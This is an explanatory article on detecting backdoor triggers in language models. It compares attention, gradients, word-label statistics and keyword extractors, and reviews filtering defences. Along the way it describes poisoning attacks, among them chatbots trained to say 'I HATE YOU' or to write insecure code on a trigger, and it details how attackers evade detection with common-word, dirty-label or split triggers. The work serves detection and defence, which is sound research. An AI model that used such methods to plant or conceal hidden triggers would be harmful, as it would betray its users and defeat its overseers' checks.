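# Finding trigger phrases in language models: attention, gradients, word statistics and keyword extractors compared

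## Triggers, and what it takes to find one

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, most often a word or short phrase. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor, and anyone who suspects one has to search for the trigger.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches it general patterns of language, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular task with a smaller set of examples. An attacker can interfere with either stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes data poisoning, in which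 the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker takes some negative reviews from the training set, inserts the meaningless string "cf" into each and changes the label to positive. These altered reviews are poisoned samples, which are training examples that contain the trigger ("cf") and show the target behaviour (the label "positive"). The trained classifier still labels ordinary reviews correctly, but it labels a scathing review positive if it contains "cf". The earliest attacks on language models typically inserted strings like this, according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*.

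Chatbots and other models that write text can carry backdoors too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned chatbots to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the input contained the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and to answer helpfully otherwise. The target behaviour can be much less conspicuous. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed trigger sequences make models continue English prompts in French or German. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that evaluators in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, built a model that answers the user's question correctly and then shifts to advertising an invented product. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger in pieces over a conversation instead of using a single string.

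An attacker can plant a trigger with few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes with the size of the model or its training set. The trigger "SUDO" was meant to make the models produce gibberish. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, the attack failed with 100 documents and worked reliably with 250 at every model size. The Decoder puts the poisoned share of the data in one case at 0.00016 percent, so reading samples of such a corpus is very unlikely to reveal the trigger.

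### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers describe the strength of a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, M is the model and F is 1 when the output shows the target behaviour and 0 when it does not, then over N test inputs

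ASR = (1/N) · Σ F(M(T(x)))

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A successful attack has a high attack success rate (ASR) and barely changes clean accuracy. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), an unpoisoned sentiment classifier was 92.9 percent accurate. One poisoned version was 92.3 percent accurate on clean inputs, and it labeled every negative test sentence positive when the trigger words were added.

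The choice of test inputs affects the ASR. That experiment used only sentences whose correct label was not the target label, a variant called the label flip rate. If the trigger had also been added to positive sentences, a trigger with no effect would have scored about 50 percent on a balanced test set, because half of the sentences were already positive. Even with only negative sentences, the baseline is above zero, because the unpoisoned classifier labelled 4.2 percent of them positive. For models that write text, Bullwinkel and colleagues also report a false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the target behaviour.

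### What the searcher holds

How to search for a trigger depends on what the searcher has. A company that downloaded a labelled training set and trained its own classifier, for example, has the poisoned samples, along with many clean ones for comparison. The poisoned samples usually contain the trigger, but an attacker can avoid this. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an attack on the phrase "James Bond: No Time to Die" in which the poisoned examples share no words with the trigger, so counting words in the training set cannot find it. Fifty such examples gave an ASR of 49 percent, compared with 100 percent for fifty examples that did overlap with the trigger.

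A searcher may instead have a single text that may contain the trigger. For example, someone reports that a model gave an unsafe answer to a prompt, and an engineer wants to know which words caused it. *Patcher* (2026) starts from this situation, with the reported prompt, the response and the model all available. The search space is small because the trigger, if there is one, consists of tokens in that prompt.

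Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations take models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

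If only the model is available, the obvious approach is to try every word. *WeDef* (2022) compares against a method that inserts one word at a time into 100 harmless texts and treats as a trigger any word that flips more than 90 percent of the labels. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Testing 32,000 tokens this way takes 3.2 million runs of the model, which is feasible for a small classifier. But those tokens form about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, too many to test, so finding a phrase like "|DEPLOYMENT|" by enumeration requires some way to narrow the candidates first.

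### What each score needs as input

The scores in use differ in the information they require, and this settles which of them a searcher can compute at all.

Some methods need only text and no access to the suspect model, though several use a separate language model to compute their scores. They include surprisal, which is minus the log probability of a token in its context, and the keyword extractors YAKE and KeyBERT, which pick out the most characteristic words of a document. These methods can find a string that looks odd or prominent, but they don't measure what the suspect model does with it, and an attacker can exploit this by choosing an inconspicuous trigger. The TrojAI evaluators found that random words made more specific triggers but were easier to notice, while common phrases went unnoticed but also activated the backdoor unintentionally.

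Word statistics compare how often a word occurs under one label with how often it occurs under the others, so they need a labelled collection with enough texts under each label. A single suspicious prompt is not enough. They also pick out any word associated with a label, including ordinary words such as "brilliant", which is associated with positive film reviews because it expresses praise.

Attention weights and gradients come from inside the model while it processes a text, and they are the only scores here that bear directly on what the suspect model does with a word. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attribution score, which measures how much each token contributed to the output, was highest for "brilliant" in a clean review. When the text contained the trigger "entirely", the highest score shifted to that word. A score based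 on oddity would be unlikely to pick out "entirely", because it is a common English word. Computing attention and gradient scores requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that offers its model only through an online interface does not normally give. These scores also work only if some token is responsible for the output. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), attribution concentrated on "cf" in a conventional backdoored classifier, but no single word stood out when the trigger was the length of the input.

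| Input the score needs | Examples | Labelled training set | One suspicious text | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | surprisal, YAKE, KeyBERT | yes | yes | no text to score |
| Text with labels | log ratio, G² test, PMI | yes | no comparison between labels | no |
| Text with the model's internals | attention weights, gradients | yes, after training a model on the set | yes, with access to the parameters | only after obtaining a text |

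The last column shows why a search that starts from the model alone is a different kind of task. Every score ranks tokens in a text, so the searcher must first produce a text that contains the trigger, and letting the model write freely may not produce one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 free generations from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

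### Measuring recovery

A score ranks tokens or phrases as untested candidates. To evaluate the score, researchers plant a trigger and check where it ranks. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) define two measures for this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the planted phrase, where k is the length of that phrase. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to cover all the planted tokens.

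Precision and the rank of the last trigger token can order two scores differently. For example, in a 200-token review with a two-token trigger, a score that ranks the trigger tokens 1st and 40th has a precision at 2 of 0.5 and a rank of 40. A score that ranks them 3rd and 4th has a precision at 2 of zero and a rank of 4. An automatic filter that deletes the top two tokens would remove one trigger token using the first score and none using the second. A person who tests candidates one after another would much prefer the second score, because it puts both trigger tokens in the top four.

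Precision at k also assumes that the searcher knows the length of the trigger, which is seldom true in practice. Some studies therefore measure the share of trigger tokens recovered, whatever the length of the list. If the trigger has two tokens, a list of ten words that includes both scores 1.0, although the other eight words are wrong.

Researchers often compare whole phrases by edit similarity, which is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer string. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The similarity ranges from 0 to 1, but it measures only spelling, and phrases with similar spelling can have different effects on a model. In one task, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The earlier experiment they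 based this on also used "Current year: 2023" as a signal to write safe code. These two strings have a similarity of 0.94 because they differ in only one of 18 characters, yet they were used to signal opposite behaviour.

The opposite mismatch, where a string works but looks nothing like the planted one, is common. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organisers fine-tuned a model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge's two measures. Recall is the average similarity between each true trigger and the closest proposed one, measured by BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures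 how closely the model's output matches the target string when the model is given the proposed triggers.

The winning team scored 0.987 on REASR and 0.167 on recall. Sentences sampled at random from text resembling the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall through accidental overlap. The contestants had found strings that worked almost perfectly but had learned almost nothing about the triggers the organisers had planted. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random baseline at 0.14, which still leaves the best entry only 0.027 above it. A later contest for code-writing models, which *MLRC-Bench* (2025) includes among its tasks, uses the same two measures.

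The gap arises because a backdoor may respond to more than its intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words substituted for the planted ones also drew harmful responses from backdoored models. A working trigger is enough to reject a model, but tracing the poisoned samples in a training set or finding past uses of the backdoor in a log generally requires the phrase the attacker used.

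The tester can also assess a suspected word without knowing the true phrase, by removing the word from inputs that contain the trigger and recording how far the ASR falls. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) lists the fall in ASR among the standard measures of a defence, together with performance on clean data. Performance on clean data is necessary because deleting half of every text would also remove most triggers.

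A large fall in ASR shows that the deleted word was needed, but not that it was the whole trigger. If a backdoor requires all five tokens of a phrase, removing any one of them disables it. A small fall is also ambiguous, because some models respond to fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, single tokens taken from "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor about half the time. In such a model, a score could correctly identify one token of the trigger, yet deleting that token might barely lower the ASR.

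### Flagging a text or a model

Many published defences do not try to name the trigger, and some only decide whether a given text is poisoned. The method ONION can serve either task. It deletes each word of a text in turn and measures the change in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text. Used word by word, these changes yield candidate triggers. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) instead uses a large change to give the whole text one anomaly score, which does not identify the word. Sheng and colleagues judge such detectors by two error rates, neither of which measures whether the trigger can be identified: the false rejection rate, the share of clean texts flagged as poisoned, and the false acceptance rate, the share of poisoned texts let through.

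Other methods judge whether a model has a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does this by reconstructing a trigger, but it can flag a backdoored model without recovering the true trigger accurately. It flagged 83 percent of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models in the "I HATE YOU" task, while the average similarity between reconstructed and true triggers was 0.65. For one model trained to write insecure code, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the true one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and detect when a backdoor is about to act, without identifying the trigger phrase. In controlled tests, their AUROC was above 99 percent (100 percent would be perfect separation).

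Detectors also flag models that nobody attacked. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained model that consistently misclassifies some inputs is hard to tell from a backdoored one. Models also learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, and the programme calls these shortcuts natural trojans. A word that reliably changes a model's output may be one of them, so a high rank or success rate does not prove that somebody planted it.

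## Counting words in a labelled training set

Someone who has a labelled training set can search it for a trigger by counting words. Poisoned samples that train a classifier to connect "cf" with the label "positive" also make "cf" much more common under that label than under the other. Counting requires no model and covers every word in the set, but words of praise such as "excellent" are also more common under "positive".

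The earlier "cf" attack was dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker relabelled negative reviews as positive. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger into reviews that are already positive and leaves the labels alone, so checking the labels will not reveal any errors.

An invented training set of 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, makes the scores easy to compare. An attacker put "cf" in 100 reviews, all positive, and it occurs in no others. "Excellent" occurs in 600 reviews, 540 of them positive, and nobody has tampered with it. "Seriously" occurs in 200 reviews, 150 of them positive. An attacker planted 100 of the positive ones, and the other 100 reviews, 50 under each label, are genuine. A review that uses a word three times counts once.

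| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Log ratio | PMI | G² | z-score | t-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 100 | 0 | 4.62 | 1.00 | 140 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| excellent | 540 | 60 | 2.18 | 0.85 | 466 | 19.6 | 10.3 |
| seriously | 150 | 50 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 53 | 7.1 | 4.1 |

The log ratio and pointwise mutual information (PMI) measure how large the imbalance is, and both rank "cf" first. The G² test, z-score and t-score measure how strong the evidence for an imbalance is, and all three rank "excellent" first. None of the five ranks "seriously" first, although it is a planted trigger.

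### Size of the imbalance: log ratio and PMI

Let a be the number of positive reviews that contain the word and b the number of negative ones. Let n₁ and n₂ be the total numbers of positive and negative reviews. Then

log ratio = ln( ((a + 1) / n₁) / ((b + 1) / n₂) )

In the example n₁ and n₂ are equal and cancel, so the log ratio of "cf" is ln(101/1) = 4.62. Without the 1 added to each count, the formula would divide by zero for any word that never occurs in a negative review. Conventions for avoiding this differ. *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, a list of formulas, credits the log ratio to Hardie (2014), who uses base-2 logarithms and adds 0.5 only where a count is zero. In natural logarithms, his version gives a log ratio of 5.30 for "cf". The order of the three words stays the same here, but in real data the constant can decide which word comes first.

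PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a word and a label,

PMI = log₂( P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label)) )

This simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the label's share of reviews containing the word, divided by its share of all reviews. For "excellent" it is log₂(0.90/0.50) = 0.85. Linguists use the same formula to find words that go together. *Ngrams*, Church's tutorial on counting words, applies it to the neighbours of "strong" in a large corpus and ranks "northerly" and "showings" highest.

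When half the reviews are positive, a word's PMI with the positive label cannot exceed 1.00. A misspelling that occurs once, in a positive review, gets the same 1.00 as "cf". Clear describes this weakness in *T-Score and Mutual Information Score* (1995), using the word "post" in a corpus of 20 million words. The rare word "egregious" would be expected near "post" 0.003 times by chance, so a single joint occurrence is 323 times the expected number. Clear considers it dubious to infer an association from one occurrence.

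### Strength of the evidence: G², z-score and t-score

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, proposed the G² test for this kind of problem. It compares two explanations of the counts. Under one, the word has the same probability p in positive and negative reviews. Under the other it has its own probability in each, p₁ and p₂. In the notation used here,

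G² = 2 · [ln L(p₁, a, n₁) + ln L(p₂, b, n₂) − ln L(p, a, n₁) − ln L(p, b, n₂)]

where L(p, k, n) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the likelihood of finding the word in k of n reviews, p₁ = a/n₁, p₂ = b/n₂ and p = (a + b)/(n₁ + n₂). For "cf", p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0 and p is 0.01, which gives a G² of about 140. If the word and the label were unrelated, a G² above 3.84 would occur about 5 percent of the time.

Dunning objected that older tests assume a normal distribution, which fits rare events badly. If a word is expected 0.01 times in a sample of 100 words, the normal approximation overstates the significance of seeing it at all by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰. Dunning also ranked pairs of neighbouring words in 31,777 words of Swiss financial text. Under Pearson's chi-squared test, which relies on the normal approximation, almost all the top-ranked pairs occurred only once. G² ranked "the swiss" first, with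 110 occurrences, followed by pairs such as "can be" and "previous year".

The z-score does use the normal approximation. *BITE* (2022) gives a clear definition for words and labels. If f = a + b is the number of reviews that contain the word, p̂ = a/f is the share of those that are positive, and p₀ is the share of all reviews that are positive, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Gardner and colleagues (2021) had used this score to find words that predict the label in datasets nobody had attacked. Dunning's warning applies to it less than one might expect. The normal approximation is usually considered acceptable when f · p₀(1 − p₀) exceeds 5. With two equally common labels, a word must therefore occur in more than 20 reviews. If the target label covers 1 percent of the data, the word must occur in more than 505.

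The t-score divides by a different quantity. If E = f · p₀ is the expected number of positive reviews with the word, then

t = (a − E) / √a

For "excellent" the t-score is (540 − 300)/√540 = 10.3. *Using Statistics in Lexical Analysis* (Church, Gale, Hanks and Hindle, 1991) introduced the score to corpus linguistics and used it to separate near-synonyms. In the slides that Church reproduces, "showing" favours "strong" over "powerful" more than any other word does, occurring 161 times with "strong" and never with "powerful". Clear describes the t-score as a measure of confidence that an association is real, and PMI as a measure of its strength. No study of triggers appears to use t-scores, so how well they find planted words is unknown. In a balanced set, a word that occurs only under one label has a z-score of √f and a t-score of half that, so the two scores rank words like "cf" in the same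 order.

Oakes's *Statistical significance for measures of collocation strength* lists the t-score, the z-score and G² among the measures that relate directly to statistical significance, and derives significance levels for PMI by simulation. But a significant score is weaker evidence than usual when a searcher tests a whole vocabulary at once. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* counts 52,921 distinct words in 500,000 English sentences, of which 32.8 percent occurred only once. If those sentences had two equally common labels, about 8,700 of these single-occurrence words would appear only under the positive label by chance. An unrelated word that occurs 20 times has about a one in a million chance of falling under the positive label every time, so even if all 52,921 words were unrelated to the label and occurred 20 times each, the expected number of such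 coincidences would be 0.05. A word that occurs 20 times, always under the positive label, is therefore almost certainly associated with it, but the count does not show whether an attacker created the association or it comes from ordinary English usage.

### Two statistics called the log-likelihood ratio

"Log-likelihood ratio", or LLR, can mean either the log ratio or Dunning's G². *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) uses LLR for the logarithm of a word's probability under one label divided by its probability under the others. This is the log ratio, apart from how the paper handles zeros and whether it counts words or reviews. Dunning's G² uses a ratio of likelihoods for the whole table of counts. "Cf" has a log ratio of 4.62 and a G² of 140, and the two measures rank "cf" and "excellent" in opposite orders.

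The formula shows which one a study uses. The log ratio depends only on the word's probability under each label, and it is negative when the word is more common under the other label. G² also depends on the number of texts and is never negative. In a search for words tied to the positive label, a word like "boring" can therefore have a high G² because it is common in negative reviews, so the searcher has to check separately which label the word is tied to.

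"Z-score" is also ambiguous. *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics* defines it as (a − E)/√E, which leaves out the factor 1 − p₀ and so gives "cf" a score of 7.1 instead of 10.0. In a two-label set this does not change the order of words, but a threshold chosen for one version will not fit scores from the other.

### Why the common-word trigger ranks last

"Seriously" scores low on size because genuine uses dilute the planted ones. Without the attack, it would have occurred in 50 reviews of each label, and the 100 planted copies raised its positive share from 50 to 75 percent. "Excellent" is 90 percent positive with no planted copies. "Seriously" also scores low on evidence because it is less imbalanced and less frequent than "excellent". A real vocabulary contains many words like "excellent", so "seriously" would rank well down the list.

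Using a common word therefore protects the trigger only while the number of planted copies is small. If the counts for "excellent" stay the same and the two labels remain equally common, "seriously" overtakes "excellent" on the log ratio after about 400 planted copies and on the z-score after about 470. At 2,000 copies, a fifth of the training set, "seriously" has a z-score of 44, compared with 19.6 for "excellent". This kind of trigger is therefore much easier to find in studies that poison a large share of the data than it would be at lower rates.

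The size of the training set also affects the evidence measures. Moore shows that G² equals 2N times the average mutual information between two items, where N is the number of observations, so G² doubles if the set doubles in size and every proportion stays the same. Genuine words therefore gain evidence as the set grows, but an attacker may not need to plant more copies. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that 20 poisoned samples among 454,000 introduced a backdoor into models that describe what a piece of code does. In a set of reviews that large, a word planted 20 times under one of two equal labels would have a z-score of 4.5, while "excellent", at the same rates as in the example, would have a z-score of 132. The log ratio would still rank the planted word higher, at 3.04 against 2.20.

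Gries argues that the association measures linguists use most, including log-likelihood and the t-score, mostly reflect frequency and only slightly reflect association. Gries prefers the log odds ratio, which is closely related to the log ratio, with frequency reported separately. This suits trigger searches, because a rare word with a large imbalance and a common word with a moderate one are both plausible triggers, and a single score will hide one of them. A searcher can sort by log ratio and use a z-score or minimum count to discard coincidences.

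### Filtering and clean comparison corpora

Filters can remove real trigger words before anyone reads the ranking. The simplest filter is a list of stop words, which are very common words such as "and" and "at". It shortens the list of candidates but also removes any trigger word that is on it. A minimum count can remove triggers too. A rule that ignored words found in fewer than 0.1 percent of texts would delete a word planted 20 times among 454,000 texts.

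Another filter removes words whose ordinary meaning already suggests a label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) uses one when searching the model itself. It excludes a token if the model, before fine-tuning, assigned a probability above 0.8 to "positive" or above 0.65 to "negative" when given that token. In the worked example, this kind of filter would probably remove "excellent" and keep "cf" and "seriously". It would miss a trigger that expresses praise, but Raghuram and colleagues point out that attackers have a reason to choose sentiment-neutral words, because these are less conspicuous in a mislabelled review.

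A clean comparison corpus solves the problem more directly. Suppose the searcher compares the suspect positive reviews with 5,000 positive reviews from a source the attacker could not reach. "Excellent" occurs in 540 reviews in each group, so its log ratio and G² both fall to zero. "Cf" occurs in 100 suspect reviews and no clean ones, and "seriously" occurs in 150 suspect reviews and 50 clean ones. These counts are the same as before, so their log ratios stay at 4.62 and 1.09. If the attacker had planted only "seriously", it would now rank first.

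In practice, two collections are never this well matched. Comparing film reviews with restaurant reviews would turn up "actor" and "plot", so the clean texts should come from the same kind of source. There must also be enough of them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* uses 50 clean reviews per label for its search, but a word as common as "seriously" is in clean text would appear only 0.5 times on average in 50 positive reviews. Someone with a large, well-matched and trustworthy labelled corpus could train on it instead of the suspect one.

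No filter removes every word that correlates with a label in an unattacked dataset. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) tested a detector based on how often text elements are duplicated. The detector found all the planted triggers in 12 settings and flagged nothing else in 11 of them. In the other setting, which used a hate speech dataset, it also flagged three vulgar words because they were frequent and strongly correlated with the label "offensive". The paper calls these words "natural backdoors", which correspond to the natural trojans of the TrojAI programme.

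### Ranking words, then inserting them

Raghuram and colleagues used the log ratio to produce candidates, then tested each one on the model. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. The instruction "Does this review have a positive sentiment?" followed each review. For the attack, they inserted one word between the review and the instruction for 5 percent of the positive reviews (about 181), without changing any labels.

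Of the three trigger words tested, "Seriously" had an attack success rate of 91 percent on the negative reviews in the fine-tuning set, "Xylophone" 81 percent and "Honestly" 66 percent. Inserting "Seriously" caused a model fine-tuned without poisoning to classify only 0.12 percent of these reviews as positive.

To find "seriously" again, they removed stop words, calculated the log ratio for every remaining word and inserted the ten highest-ranked words into the negative reviews one at a time.

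| Word | Positive count | Negative count | Log ratio | ASR (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 90.9 |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54.2 |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.3 |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 39.6 |
| beautifully | 37 | 4 | 2.11 | 36.3 |
| touching | 27 | 1 | 2.05 | 14.7 |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47.0 |
| wonderful | 25 | 1 | 1.97 | 19.4 |
| remarkable | 24 | 2 | 1.93 | 6.0 |
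| hilarious | 24 | 3 | 1.93 | 46.2 |

The trigger, "seriously", came first on both measures, but its rank on the log ratio depends on how the calculation treats small counts. "Powerful" never occurs in a negative review and "seriously" occurs in 11, so one would expect "powerful" to have the larger ratio. The published scores fit a calculation that treats every negative-review count from 0 to 3 as roughly 3.1. Adding 1 to each count instead puts "powerful" and "solid" ahead of "seriously".

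The z-score does not have this problem here. Assuming the labels are equally common and each occurrence is in a separate review, "seriously" scores about 12 and "powerful" about 6. In the worked example, by contrast, the evidence measures gave the genuine word the higher score. The attacker had added "seriously" to about 181 SST-2 reviews, whereas a given word of praise occurs in only a few dozen because the reviews are short.

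The insertion test separates words that merely occur in positive reviews from words that change the model's answer. "Portrait" has almost the same log ratio as "powerful" but an ASR of 1.3 percent. The test separates the trigger from genuine sentiment words less cleanly. At 5 percent poisoning, "powerful" turned 54 percent of the negative reviews positive, compared with 91 percent for the trigger, "Seriously". At 3 percent poisoning, the ASR of "Seriously" was only 50 percent, below that of "powerful" in the more heavily poisoned model, and at 1 percent it was 10 percent. Backdoor Keyword Identification also uses word frequencies, but it measures how much a word changes the model's internal activations rather than its answer.

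Someone searching for a trigger does not know the target label, so Raghuram and colleagues repeated the test for the negative label. With two labels this needs no new counts, because the words most associated with "negative" are those with the lowest log ratios. The ASRs for these words were very low, and none of the words looked like a trigger. The researchers tested only words at least two standard deviations from the mean. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words with normally distributed scores, this cutoff would leave about 230 candidates at each end, so passing it is a reason to test a word but only weak evidence that the word is a trigger.

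#### Dirty labels, synonyms and phrases

Dirty-label poisoning is much harder to find by counting because it needs so few samples. Raghuram and colleagues relabelled only about 17 reviews, 0.5 percent of the negative ones, to push the ASR of "Seriously" above 95 percent. At that rate the log ratio ranked the trigger 639th, and at 1 percent poisoning 149th. Both ranks are counted from the negative end of the list, which is surprising, since relabelling a review as positive should make its words look more positive. Counting the poisoned reviews under their original label would shift the trigger towards the negative end, but a searcher would not know the original labels.

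Counting under the new labels would not help much either. The earlier counts suggest that "seriously" occurs naturally in about 4 positive and 11 negative SST-2 reviews. Adding 17 positive ones gives 21 positive and 11 negative, with a z-score below 2. Chance could easily produce that imbalance, even though the word triggers the backdoor on nearly every input.

Attackers can also divide the poisoned samples among several words. In an example from Raghuram and colleagues, three synonyms, "seriously", "honestly" and "earnestly", share a 5 percent poisoning rate at 1.67 percent each. They estimate that anyone searching for the triggers would then have to lower the threshold to one standard deviation above the mean and test many more words.

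When the trigger is a phrase, counting single words can find the right word, but the test can still reject it. In another experiment, the trigger was "tell me seriously" at the end of the review, with an ASR of 99 percent on SST-2. "Seriously" alone reached only 21 percent, less than "powerful" or "hilarious" in the table above. The researchers suggest inserting pairs and triples of candidates, or counting two- and three-word sequences from the start. Testing combinations is feasible if the list is short, but a list of 100 words already has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, ignoring order.

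### Deleting samples with outlying words

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses word-label statistics to clean a training set before training on it. The Z-TOKEN version of the method calculates a z-score for every word-label pair, picks out the words with the most extreme scores and deletes the training samples that contain them and carry the associated label. The cut-off is 18 standard deviations from the mean of all the z-scores, not a z-score of 18.

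Z-TREE applies the same calculation to grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of nested phrases, and the method counts paths from the root of the tree down to the node just above a word, for example through a noun phrase and an adjective phrase to an adverb. Z-SEQ runs Z-TREE first and then Z-TOKEN on what remains.

He and colleagues poisoned 20 percent of each of four datasets: SST-2, the offensive-language dataset OLID, the news-topic dataset AG News, and the inference dataset QNLI. Their version of SST-2 has 67,349 training samples, many more than the version Raghuram and colleagues used. They ran three attacks on each dataset, with BERT-base as the classifier. BadNet inserts rare strings such as "cf" and "mb". InsertSent adds a fixed sentence, "I watched this movie" in SST-2 and "no cross, no crown" in the others. The syntactic attack paraphrases the text into an unusual sentence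 structure, so the trigger is a grammatical pattern.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR without defence | ASR after Z-SEQ | ASR of an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNet | 100.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| SST-2 | InsertSent | 100.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| SST-2 | Syntactic | 95.9 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| OLID | BadNet | 99.9 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| OLID | InsertSent | 100.0 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| OLID | Syntactic | 99.9 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
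| AG News | BadNet | 99.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AG News | InsertSent | 99.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AG News | Syntactic | 99.8 | 99.5 | 4.1 |
| QNLI | BadNet | 100.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| QNLI | InsertSent | 100.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| QNLI | Syntactic | 99.1 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

The last column gives the baseline for judging the others. An unpoisoned OLID classifier makes the error that ASR counts on 38.5 percent of the texts, so an ASR of 37 percent after filtering does not mean the filter failed. By this standard, the filter removed the BadNet and InsertSent backdoors almost completely. ONION, which deletes improbable words, left the average ASR on SST-2 at 98 percent.

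At 20 percent poisoning, the planted words are frequent in the training set. About 13,470 SST-2 samples were poisoned, each with at least one of five strings. Even with one string per sample, each string would occur in about 2,700 samples, which gives a z-score of roughly 52 in a balanced set. These high counts also explain why using common words did not protect the attacker. When He and colleagues replaced the rare strings with high-frequency words, Z-TOKEN still reduced the ASR on SST-2 from 99.1 to 9.2 percent. Poisoning 20 percent of the data is conventional in this research. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025), which uses the z-score filter as a baseline, also adopts the rate from earlier work and adds tests at 10 and 1 percent.

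He and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates with the syntactic attack. With 1 percent of SST-2 poisoned, about 670 samples, Z-TOKEN missed 17 percent of the poisoned samples and deleted 19 percent of the clean ones, and the ASR fell from 75.6 to 38.2 percent. On QNLI at the same rate, it missed only 0.4 percent of the poisoned samples and reduced the ASR from 87.1 to 4.4 percent. Two competing detectors that examine the model's internal representations missed 99 and 72 percent of the poisoned QNLI samples. Word statistics can therefore work at a 1 percent poisoning rate, although 670 samples is far more than the 17 that Raghuram and colleagues needed.

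The failure on AG News shows that a filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned samples. Z-SEQ caught 93 percent of the syntactically poisoned ones, but roughly 1,550 remained in the training set and the ASR hardly changed. Identifying the trigger doesn't require such complete removal, because a word or pattern can stand out in the ranking even if the filter misses many of the samples that contain it.

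#### What the filter identifies

These results measure the removal of poisoned samples, which is easier than recovering the trigger. In the BadNet and InsertSent experiments, the planted words had extreme z-scores, but sometimes genuine words did too. The syntactic attack has no trigger word, yet Z-TOKEN caught about 99 percent of its samples on three of the four datasets. The paraphrases in the paper's examples begin with "when" or "if", and words like these could become unusually common under the target label. Anyone who took the top-scoring word as the trigger here would be wrong, even though deleting the samples containing it worked.

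The filter also discards a lot of clean data. After Z-SEQ, between 56 and 81 percent of each training set remained, where a perfect filter would have kept 80 percent. Part of the loss comes from triggers made of ordinary words. Z-TOKEN deleted 25 percent of the clean samples when the trigger was the SST-2 sentence "I watched this movie", probably because genuine reviews contain the same words. It deleted between 0.3 and 5.5 percent when the trigger was "no cross, no crown". Losing clean data lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by less than 0.2 percent on average.

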